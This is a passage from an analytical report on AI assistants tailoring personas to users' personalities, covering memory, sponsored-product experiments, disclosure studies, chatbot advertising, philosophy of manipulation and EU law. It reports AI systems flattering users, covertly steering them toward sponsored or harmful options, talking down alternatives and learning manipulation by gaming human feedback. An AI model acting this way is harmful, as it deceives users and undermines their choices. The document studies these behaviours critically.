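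Memory works differently, because the system selects much of the information it uses. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, and it picks out the details relevant to a reply. The user can read a summary of what it remembers, correct it, or turn memory off, and may see a list of sources below a reply. OpenAI warns that neither the summary nor the list is complete, so a user can't be sure which facts about her shaped an answer.

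OpenAI's page presents memory as a store of preferences and details, and does not describe scoring users on the Big Five. But the small Japanese study found that ChatGPT readily infers users' traits from past chats if they ask. Memory can also override the personality a user selects. For example, if someone selects Quirky but a saved memory indicates that she prefers serious answers, ChatGPT may follow the memory.

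Feedback prompts fall between letting users choose a personality and inferring one for them. Rahman and colleagues report that ChatGPT asks people questions such as "Do you like this personality?" and uses the answers to adapt how it communicates. The user knowingly gives an opinion, but the system has to work out what to change. OpenAI was misled by the same signal, what users like, in April 2025. Asking whether last month's advice had turned out well would be less likely to reward flattery, though users would find the question harder to answer.

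### Rules and tests

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document has "an entire section" on sycophancy, but that OpenAI had still released a model with clearly different goals. The rule existed before the update, but OpenAI had no test in place to stop the release of a model that broke it.

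OpenAI acknowledged in its second account that stating goals is not enough without strong tests of whether models meet them. It promised such tests but gave no results in that account. The outside study that Scientific American describes measured the behaviour the rule discourages, but an average across chatbots can't show whether a particular company follows its own rules.

A general sycophancy score is not enough to test for targeted manipulation, as the results for the model trained with 2% gameable users showed. A tester would need to ask an assistant the same questions from many accounts with different histories, including some that suggest loneliness, anxiety or dependence on the assistant, and compare the advice each received. Some differences would be legitimate, since a nervous traveller may need a gentler explanation. But if the assistant told only the anxious-seeming accounts that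 they needed the $140 add-on, the insurer would need to explain why, even if it had never told the assistant to treat them differently.

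## Sponsored recommendations and the effect of disclosure

Comparing accounts with different histories could reveal that an assistant steers its anxious customers, but few of those customers would hear about it. A simpler remedy is to tell users during the conversation that the assistant is promoting something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this remedy on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books.

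### A shop where one book in five was sponsored

Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, averaging $7.40 in price, and chose one to receive after the study. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored, but most participants were not told. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were on average no better than the others, and people choosing without influence should have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

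One group used an ordinary search page, which put the sponsored books at the top of each page of results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that looked up five books at a time, one of them sponsored. For the first of these groups, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For the second, it had instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored book. The third used the same persuasive chatbot, but read a warning that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each one. For the last group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

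Each person who used a chatbot got one of five models at random. Three came from American companies (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two from Chinese ones (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2). The researchers found no reliable differences between the models.

After choosing, participants could keep their book or swap it for $1. They also said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. A person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the $1 again.

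| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | –1.2 (could be chance) |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | –3.2 |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | –5.2 |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | –5.0 |
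| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about –5 |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made a difference of only 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points.

Even when the chatbot hid its intent, the share of people who bought sponsored books was 13.8 percentage points higher than with the neutral chatbot. In the eight-week political experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden arguments would have shifted a vote by about 1 percentage point. A shopper is much easier to persuade than a voter because she has asked for a recommendation and probably has no firm opinion of the books on offer.

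Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, and 14.6% did when it hid its intent. Those who noticed usually named the right books. About three-quarters of participants used AI assistants at least a few times a week, so people evidently don't learn to spot a sales pitch just by using chatbots. Training might work better, and Salvi and colleagues list AI literacy among the factors that future experiments should examine.

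### How the models sold the books

The persuasive chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average and far more enthusiastic. It was also 65 percentage points more likely to connect these books to what the reader had said about her tastes. Outright false claims were rare.

It also undersold the other books. It gave them caveats and warnings 55 points more often than it did sponsored books, and flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. These two tactics were the best predictors of whether someone took a sponsored book. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the sales. But it suggests that labels have a weakness, because a "Sponsored" label on one book gives the reader no reason to doubt what the chatbot says about the other four.

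Connecting a book to a reader's tastes is a form of argument tailoring, but the researchers did not match the chatbot's persona to anyone's personality or choose sponsored books to suit the reader. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a sales instruction without personality matching. Salvi and colleagues think a real advertiser who added personalisation could do even better, though most experiments on matching suggest that it would add much less than the instruction does.

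Between 30% and 39% of participants in each group kept their book when first offered the $1, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, since those who had merely given in would have taken the money. But the chatbot only steered people from one relevant book to another, so they lost little by following it, whereas the travel insurer's customer would lose $140 on cover she already has. Most people in every group also preferred a dollar to a book that typically sells for about $7, so they can't have cared much which one they had chosen.

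When the persuaded groups learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in eight of those who had kept it. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels all along. These people must have learned something from the explanation that the labels had not conveyed, perhaps that the chatbot had been trying to manipulate them.

### What a 5.7-point reduction can show

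The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for this 5.7-point difference runs from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1 point. The researchers made ten comparisons between the five groups. After correction for these comparisons, the interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8 points, and the *p*-value rises from .10 to .47.

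The experiment had about 400 people per group, a size chosen to detect differences of around 10 percentage points. If labels really reduce sponsored choices by 5.7 points, an experiment of this size would get a significant result only about 37% of the time without the correction, and about 14% with it. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 1,170 people per group, even without the correction.

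The result is therefore compatible with labels having no effect or a fairly large benefit. The best estimate is that they removed 5.7 of the 34.4 points that persuasion had added, or a sixth, while the most favourable end of the wider interval is 44%. A reduction of 5.7 points would change 57,000 choices in every million, which is worth having if labels cost almost nothing. But labels were far from enough in this experiment, because the labelled chatbot still sold sponsored books to twice as many people as the neutral one.

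The comparison has other weaknesses. The group without labels took part in January 2026 and the group with labels took part in a separate study in February, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Everyone who saw the labels also read the warning, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. The chatbot also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, and labels might work better if it could not do that.

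The detection score of 35.1% may understate how many people noticed the "Sponsored" labels on their screens. The question was about bias, and someone can read the label without concluding that the chatbot is biased.

Hiding the chatbot's intent reduced sponsored choices by 20.5 points, because the chatbot had to tone down its pitch, while the warning and labels reduced them by 5.7 points. On these figures, a company would make more sales with a labelled assistant than with a subtle one.

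### Warning people that a message fits their personality

A "Sponsored" label does not show whether the seller has tailored the message to the buyer. In their 2024 experiments, Matz's team found that disclosing the tailoring made little difference, but their groups were small. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested disclosure more thoroughly in the three studies reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

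The studies used the text of real political advertisements that had run on Facebook in Britain, and a language model estimated how well each would suit people high or low in openness. All participants had unusually high or low openness scores. Each rated five advertisements that did not match their openness and ten that did. A pop-up covered five of the matching advertisements, chosen at random, until the participant closed it. In the last two studies, the pop-up warned that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably a case of psychological microtargeting.

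| Study | Participants | Advantage of matched advertisements, on a 5-point scale | Reduction with the warning | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 37% |

The reduction was statistically significant only in the last study, and only just (*p* = .046). Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no meaningful effect, based partly on an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore (here, up to 0.126 points). They consider this finding a concern for laws that rely on transparency, such as the EU's AI Act.

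That threshold is generous. The advantage of matching was only 0.149 to 0.215 points, so a warning could have removed more than half of it and still counted as negligible. A rough pooling of the three studies suggests that the warning lowered ratings by about 0.04 points, or a quarter of the advantage, so it probably gives some protection, though weak.

Some people may have taken the warning as a recommendation, since it told them the advertisement suited them. They also knew the researchers had their personality scores from earlier surveys, and people object less to this than to a company secretly inferring their traits. Kim, Barasz and John found in 2019 that advertisements became less effective when people learned that the advertiser had used information inferred about them or collected elsewhere. A warning about an assistant that had secretly estimated a user's neuroticism might therefore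 have more effect than this one.

The studies also measured only ratings, so the warning might still have stopped some people from clicking.

### Learning to recognise one's own trait

The pop-up did not show which trait an advertisement targeted. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) tried to help people work this out themselves. In their first experiment, 284 British women looked at the ten beauty advertisements from the 2017 Facebook campaign and judged whether each was aimed at someone with their personality. About half had just answered eight questions about extraversion and seen how their score compared with other people's, and this group was right 90% of the time. The others, who had answered questions about technology, were right 64% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

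A second experiment, with 544 women, tested parts of this exercise separately. Those who only read a description of extraversion were right 72% of the time, hardly better than the 70% for those who read an unrelated description. Those who also answered the questions, without seeing their score, were right 83% of the time. Explaining the trait evidently did little unless people also thought about where they stood on it.

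A short questionnaire is cheap, and people can take it without the advertiser's cooperation. But the instructions told these women that the advertisements targeted different personality types, and the questionnaire made them think about the relevant trait. The insurer's customer would not know which of her traits to consider, and a reassuring tone is harder to recognise than a slogan like "Love the spotlight".

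Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not measure whether recognising an advertisement made it less persuasive. In the investment experiment, people noticed the tailored arguments but were still influenced by them.

### Five things to tell a user

"Disclosure" can refer to at least five different statements, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. The travel insurer's assistant could make any of them:

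| What the user learns | What the assistant might write | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| This is an AI | "I'm an AI assistant." | Matz's team found no clear effect on written advertisements |
| This is paid for | "A partner company pays us to show you this cover." | Salvi and colleagues found a reduction of 5.7 points, which could be chance |
| This is adapted to you | "I've adjusted my tone to suit you." | Carrella and colleagues found a small reduction in ratings at most |
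| These are the traits we inferred | "We estimate that you worry more than most people." | Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues improved recognition with people's own scores, but did not measure influence |
| This is my goal | "My instructions are to sell you the add-on." | The warning by Salvi and colleagues revealed part of the goal |

The insurer's customer would probably learn least from the disclosures that researchers have tested most directly. She can already see that she is talking to an AI, and a company's assistant may not show a paid-placement label when it sells the company's own product.

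Showing a user her inferred traits would let her correct a wrong estimate, which is useful because estimates from ordinary chats are so poor. The experiments by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues come close to this, but they showed participants their scores from a questionnaire they had just filled in, not a company's guess. Someone who reads that an insurer considers her neurotic might be offended enough to leave, which would also protect her.

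Disclosing the goal addresses the problem most directly, since it tells the user why the assistant is recommending the add-on. The warning in the e-book experiment told people that the chatbot would promote some products, but not that it had been instructed to change their minds or that it might talk down the alternatives. They learned the full purpose only after choosing. The share keeping their book then fell by 5 points, but that can't show how they would have chosen if they had known from the start.

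### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google's assistants

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the Free and Go plans see the ads below ChatGPT's replies and, more recently, while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the ads are labeled, run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers, and that the model has no access to them by default.

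If that separation holds, these advertisements resemble the neutral chatbot in the e-book experiment much more than the persuasive one, so the 61.2% is not a forecast of their effect. Salvi and colleagues propose separating recommendations from promotion as one remedy.

Users' chats help select the advertisements they see. ChatGPT's advertising system always considers the current conversation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction between advertisers. If personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. If the user declines personalisation, it uses the current topic and limited details such as general location and device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT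 users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Personalised advertisements were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

OpenAI says that advertisers never see users' chats or memories, and that advertisements do not appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Advertisers still have considerable control over whom they reach. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes how the news site 404 Media tested the system by running two advertisements in ChatGPT. Advertisers can write "context hints" about the conversations they want to appear in. They can also target particular users by uploading a list of more than 25,000 email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers.

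Neither tool explicitly targets personality, but a company could probably use either to match advertisements to it. An insurer that had estimated its customers' neuroticism could upload a list of the most anxious and show them a reassuring advertisement. A hint about travellers who fear missing a connection could be a rough proxy for a trait, as Likes were on Facebook.

Google shows advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In October 2026 it announced that it would expand them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions, and it promised to label them clearly (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). The same month, it changed its privacy policy so that information from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive can shape these advertisements, according to *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*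 (Osmundson, 2026). Google is also preparing advertisements for its Gemini chatbot. It was hiring an engineering director to develop advertisements that use clues from several messages in a chat, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026). Google later made the job title less explicit but kept the description of the advertising work.

OpenAI reported in March that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is only mildly reassuring, because in the investment experiment people's decisions changed even though their trust did not. ChatGPT users can open a menu to see why they were shown an advertisement, and can view the topics the system uses to choose their advertisements. Facebook has a similar button, "Why am I seeing this?", which Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues criticise for giving superficial explanations,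 and only when users ask.

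## Whether fitting a persona to a user violates autonomy

A company can tell a user that its assistant adapts to her, and even which of her traits it has estimated. Whether this disclosure makes the adaptation acceptable depends on what was wrong with it. The usual complaint is that it violates her autonomy, her capacity to make her own choices. Nobody chooses free of all influence, so critics have to explain which influences make a choice less her own. Most philosophers of manipulation would probably condemn a travel insurer's assistant that plays on a customer's fear to sell her cover she already has. They disagree about cases where the insurer discloses what it is doing or the cover is worth buying.

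### Influence she cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. Someone who persuades offers arguments or incentives openly, and someone who coerces removes every acceptable option but one. In both cases the target knows what is going on and can take it into account, whereas a manipulator gets her to act without her realising why.

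They illustrate this with a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they tempt her without manipulating her, because she can see what they are doing. But suppose they know she worries about her weight, and secretly arrange to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. They have then manipulated her, even though she stays sober and agrees that this is better.

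Susser and colleagues treat hiddenness as the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation. They add that manipulators usually exploit a weakness, which may come from the target's personality, and that targeting one person's weaknesses is more worrying because it is more likely to work. The insurer's assistant does all of this. It uses a protective voice because software has scored the customer as anxious, and she knows about neither the score nor the reason for the voice.

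The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can say how much of an influence must be visible to the person it affects. For example, nobody expects a cigarette packet to explain the psychology behind its graphic warnings. Susser and colleagues answer that an influence is hidden if it violates assumptions people can normally rely on. Smokers assume that health officials want them to stop smoking. If the alcohol industry had paid officials to print the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking instead, smokers could rightly feel manipulated.

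The insurer's customer can safely assume that the assistant is polite and that the company wants to sell her things, but she would not assume that the assistant sounds protective because anxious people buy more from a protective voice. If the insurer told her this while she was deciding, she could give the voice less weight. On this account, the insurer would then no longer be manipulating her, even if she bought the add-on.

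### Influence that spoils her reasoning

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how hard this is to make precise. If bypassing reason means that the target doesn't deliberate at all, as in popular stories about subliminal advertising, then the insurer isn't manipulating its customer, who thinks about the add-on before buying it. If it means any influence other than giving reasons, then dressing smartly for an interview is manipulation, and so is speaking gently. Several philosophers focus instead on influence that makes someone's reasoning worse.

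*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the choice. The insurer's assistant makes its customer more afraid than her trip warrants and draws her attention to foreign hospitals instead of the policy she already holds. It would still be manipulating her if it disclosed that it had matched its voice to her neuroticism but kept frightening her.

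Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as influencer-centred because it depends on what the influencer intends. In the 1996 version, the influencer's own standards also decide what counts as faulty, so an insurer that sincerely thought every anxious traveller should be terrified would not be manipulating them by terrifying them. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, apply an objective standard. This is easier to use on an assistant that learned its manner from sales figures or approval, because the people at the company may have no view about how frightened customers ought to be.

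In 2025 Noggle widened his account to include pressure, arguing that someone who gives in against her better judgement also makes a mistake. This would cover a user who sees through a companion chatbot's plea to stay but stays anyway. Susser and colleagues would say she merely acted for a bad reason, because nothing was hidden from her.

### Influence chosen without regard to her reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, looks at why the influencer chose a particular method. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if they try to get a person to do something without regard for whether their method reveals any reasons she may have for doing it. A rough test is whether they would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride therefore manipulates her even if the car suits her, provided he would have done so anyway.

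Klenk argues that manipulation can be open. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing, who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows how the targeting works and who profits from it, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. He also objects that if manipulation ends as soon as the target sees through it, whether the seller has manipulated her depends on how alert she is. Governments might conclude that they should train the public to be alert and leave sellers alone. Susser and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing to judge manipulative practices, meaning strategies that one should expect to result in manipulation, whether or not they succeed on a given customer.

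Under Klenk's test, whether the insurer is manipulating anxious customers depends on how it chose the protective voice. If it tried several voices on them and kept the one that sold most, it is manipulating them, even if it tells them so and the add-on is good value. It is not manipulating them if it kept the voice that left them best able to say what their policies covered. An outsider could check this from the company's records of what it measured, so the test is more practical than it first sounds. But by the same test, a great deal of ordinary selling is also manipulation. Klenk accepts this and treats "manipulation" as a morally neutral word, so he needs a further argument to show that the insurer is doing wrong.

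Applied to four versions of the case, the accounts give these verdicts:

| What the insurer does | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty beliefs or emotions (Noggle) | Disregard for her reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly plays on her fear to sell cover she already has | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Does the same, but tells her about the estimate and the sales goal | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if it still tries to frighten her unduly | Manipulation |
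| Accurately describes skiing cover she needs, in a voice secretly chosen because it sells | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Explains her existing policy, in a voice secretly chosen because anxious people follow it better | Arguable | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

The "arguable" verdict depends on what customers can be expected to assume. Most people expect a helper to adjust its tone, but fewer expect it to keep an estimate of their neuroticism.

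### Manipulated into a good choice

Suppose the skier buys the cover because of the voice, breaks her leg, and the insurer pays her hospital bill. She is much better off, so if the insurer wronged her, it didn't do so by harming her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because it harms people. An assistant can also harm the skier without wronging her, as when it explains the terms fairly and she declines the cover and then breaks her leg.

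*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes the money people may lose when they are manipulated from a deeper harm to their autonomy. It argues that a person can be manipulated even into a choice she would have made anyway, because people care about making up their own minds as well as about the result. It borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better.

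Other philosophers give autonomy less weight. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves the choice with its target. She adds that people who value their autonomy would not want to eliminate all manipulation, since courtship, for instance, involves a good deal of it. Anne Barnhill limits manipulation to influence that typically works against the target's interests, which might excuse the sale to the skier. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes an independent right, which in the insurer's case might be a right to privacy.

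Scanlon's example also seems to fit insurance poorly, since hardly anyone expresses their taste through their choice of travel cover. Susser and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate more interference as consumers than as voters. If the insurer wrongs the well-covered skier, the wrong is probably minor, and she may object more to the secret profile than to the way it steered her.

### The case for adapting

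Teachers, doctors and salespeople adjust their manner all the time, and people think better of them for it. A doctor who slows down for a frightened patient helps her take in the diagnosis. An assistant has to have some manner too, and using the same one with everyone is not neutral, since a brisk manner suits calm users and serves anxious ones badly. Many users also ask for adaptation, for example by choosing one of ChatGPT's personalities.

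Susser and colleagues think an autonomous person deliberates with her emotions as well as her beliefs, and must be able to give reasons she endorses for what she did. On this view, the right persona can increase a person's autonomy. For example, a patient explanation may help a worried customer think through a decision and give reasons she endorses for it. This benefit is plausible but largely untested, because researchers have mostly measured liking and persuasion rather than understanding.

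Shlomo Cohen goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He considers it manipulation even to soothe someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly, and he concludes that manipulation is not typically bad.

Defenders of adaptation sometimes make too much of the fact that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation in terms of survival or death, or at least mention one of them first, and the choice affects what patients decide. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other either, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival off the train to make him late for a job interview. The defence of adaptation is strongest when the deployer chooses the assistant's manner for the user's benefit.

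### How an assistant differs from a teacher

The most obvious difference is conflict of interest. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which vary. A doctor is supposed to serve the patient, while a car buyer knows that the salesman wants a sale. The insurer's assistant has the salesman's goal but talks to the user like a caring doctor. This is a serious objection, but it counts against the hidden sales goal more than against the matching, because it applies just as well to an insurer that uses one protective voice for everybody.

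People also worry about scale, because one company can adapt to millions of customers at once. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whom Simon cites, estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Scale makes any wrong greater, but giving a helpful explanation doesn't become wrong because a company does it for millions of people.

The insurer also knows far more about the customer than she knows about it. A salesman and his customer can read each other's faces, but the insurer has her policy, an estimate of her personality and the results of thousands of earlier chats. If the estimate is wrong, she can't correct it, because she doesn't know it exists.

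A persona has no stable character behind it. A teacher who is gentle with a nervous pupil is the same person the next day, and over a year the pupil learns how far to trust her. A company can rewrite its assistant's persona overnight and can set it independently of the assistant's goal, so the persona's warmth is not evidence of goodwill. People are used to treating warmth as such evidence, and a deployer can exploit this normally reliable assumption. Still, a call-centre worker reading from a friendly script and a warm assistant that never adapts both raise milder versions of the same problem.

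The objection most specific to adaptation is that users can't easily compare what they were told. Everybody sees the same billboard, so a competitor or a journalist can challenge it. If two sisters ask an insurer's assistant the same question and only the anxious one hears about hospital bills, neither has reason to suspect the difference unless they compare chats. Medical consultations are private too, but a patient can get a second opinion, and her doctor answers to a professional body.

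An insurer could meet much of this objection by giving every customer the same facts about cover and price, adapting only the tone and not the arguments, and letting auditors test the assistant from different accounts. This would not fully solve the problem, because training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate.

### What agreeing to personalisation covers

The insurer might point out that its customer ticked a box accepting a "personalised experience". She probably took this to mean that the assistant would remember her name, her trip and her earlier questions. Inferring her neuroticism goes further, because she never supplied that information, and using it to sell to her goes further still. Similarly, a patient who lets her doctor read her medical records has not agreed to let him use them to sell her vitamins.

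For Susser and colleagues, an influence is open only if the target is aware of it while she decides, so ticking a consent box a year earlier isn't enough. Medical ethicists also widely hold that manipulation invalidates consent. If an assistant uses its protective voice to ask whether it may tailor its advice, the user's agreement is therefore a poor basis for using that voice.

Consent can sometimes justify influence that would otherwise be objectionable. Theatre audiences want a play to move them, and someone might ask an assistant to nag her into saving money, in whatever tone works on her. This could still be manipulation on Klenk's account, but it would be hard to call wrong, since she chose the goal and can stop the nagging. The insurer's customer did not ask to be persuaded to buy an add-on. To get meaningful consent, the insurer would have to request separate consent for inferred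 traits, tell her that it uses them for sales, and serve her equally well if she refuses.

### Measuring manipulation apart from persuasion

Most experiments on persuasive AI can't show whether people changed their minds for good or bad reasons. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, addressed this problem by making some of the options bad for the person choosing. They define manipulation as covert influence in pursuit of a hidden objective, often by exploiting biases and emotional weaknesses, which is close to the definition by Susser and colleagues. They told the 233 participants that the study was about personalised decision-making with AI, so participants had agreed to personalisation but not to manipulation.

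Each participant considered three imaginary situations, either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included buying a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, buying one with high subscription fees, and, in the emotional situations, blaming oneself. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to an assistant running on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

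One assistant had instructions to serve the user's interests. A second, manipulative assistant earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same scoring and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Participants' decisions | Neutral assistant | Manipulative assistant | Manipulative assistant with tactics |
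|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, which would make the gap 26.5 points instead of 33.1.) The list of tactics made almost no difference to these decisions. Evidently, a deployer that gives the model a harmful goal can do this kind of harm without expertise in psychology.

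Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. Among those who used the assistant without the list for financial decisions, 86.8% found it helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their comments afterwards. Among those whose assistant had the list, 28.9% mentioned such signs. On a strict reading of the hidden-influence account, an assistant did not manipulate anyone who saw through it during the chat, even if that person followed its advice.

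All three assistants, including the neutral one, had the participant's Big Five scores from a ten-item questionnaire. Only the manipulative ones were told to consider the weaknesses that go with those traits. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a harmful goal and its instructions, but not how much the personality scores added. The groups were small, about 39 people each, and nobody spent their own money. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to manipulate.

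Google DeepMind's evaluation, published by Akbulut and colleagues in March 2026, measured manipulative tactics separately from their results. Its nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro covered public policy, investment and health in Britain, the United States and India. Akbulut and colleagues count a deliberate attempt to bypass or weaken someone's reasoning as a process harm, even if it fails, and any resulting damage as an outcome harm. They read the EU's AI Act as concerned mainly with outcomes.

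One version of the model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another had the same goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of chatting. For the policy conversations, a second AI model checked each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other version.

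More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. In public policy, both versions changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. The version told to manipulate did better on a few measures, such as reversing people's preferences between two food supplements. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because they can't tell how many people were swayed by manipulative tactics and how many by legitimate arguments. They also left highly personalised manipulation to future research.

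Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired, since conversations in which the model used them were less likely to end with people agreeing with it. Agreement was more likely when the model disparaged other groups or sowed distrust of people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade. If fear is equally ineffective in selling insurance, the assistant that dwells on foreign hospitals could be wronging its customers without selling more cover.

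## European Union rules on manipulative and personalised AI

Philosophers disagree about whether influence has to be hidden or harmful to be wrong. EU lawmakers have answered differently in different laws, none of which mentions matching an assistant to a user's personality. Suppose that the travel insurer sells in the EU, and that its assistant has judged a customer to be anxious, dwelt on foreign hospitals in a protective voice, and sold her a $140 add-on that mostly duplicates her policy. These are the main rules that might apply:

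| Law | Whom it binds | Main rule for this case |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Companies that supply or use AI systems | No manipulation that causes significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Mostly suppliers, for chatbots | Users must know they are talking to an AI |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any business dealing with consumers | No unfair, misleading or aggressive selling |
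| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Whoever decides why and how to use personal data | Limits on profiling, and a right to refuse marketing |
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms, except small ones | No deceptive design, and limits on profiled advertising |

### Manipulation under Article 5(1)(a)

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and a large company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To show that a company broke Article 5(1)(a), a regulator would need to establish a forbidden technique, a material distortion of behaviour, an impaired ability to decide, and significant harm.

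The forbidden techniques are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. "Purposefully manipulative" describes the protective voice better than "subliminal", since the customer can read every word. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply it to techniques that undermine a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. One example is a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages, to the point of causing significant harm. An insurer that told its model to play on the fears of anxious customers would probably meet this part of the test.

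Telling the customer about the technique might not be a defence. The Act's preamble also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist. Nor does "purposefully" excuse a company whose assistant learned to frighten people without being told to. The guidelines mention systems that pick up manipulation from their training data, or by gaming human feedback, as the models did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. (The guidelines don't bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means.)

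Under the next two elements, the technique must materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The Commission looks for a substantial effect rather than a minor influence. The Act refers to the "objective" or the "effect" of distorting behaviour, so a system prompt telling the assistant to frighten people into buying would be useful evidence even without sales figures.

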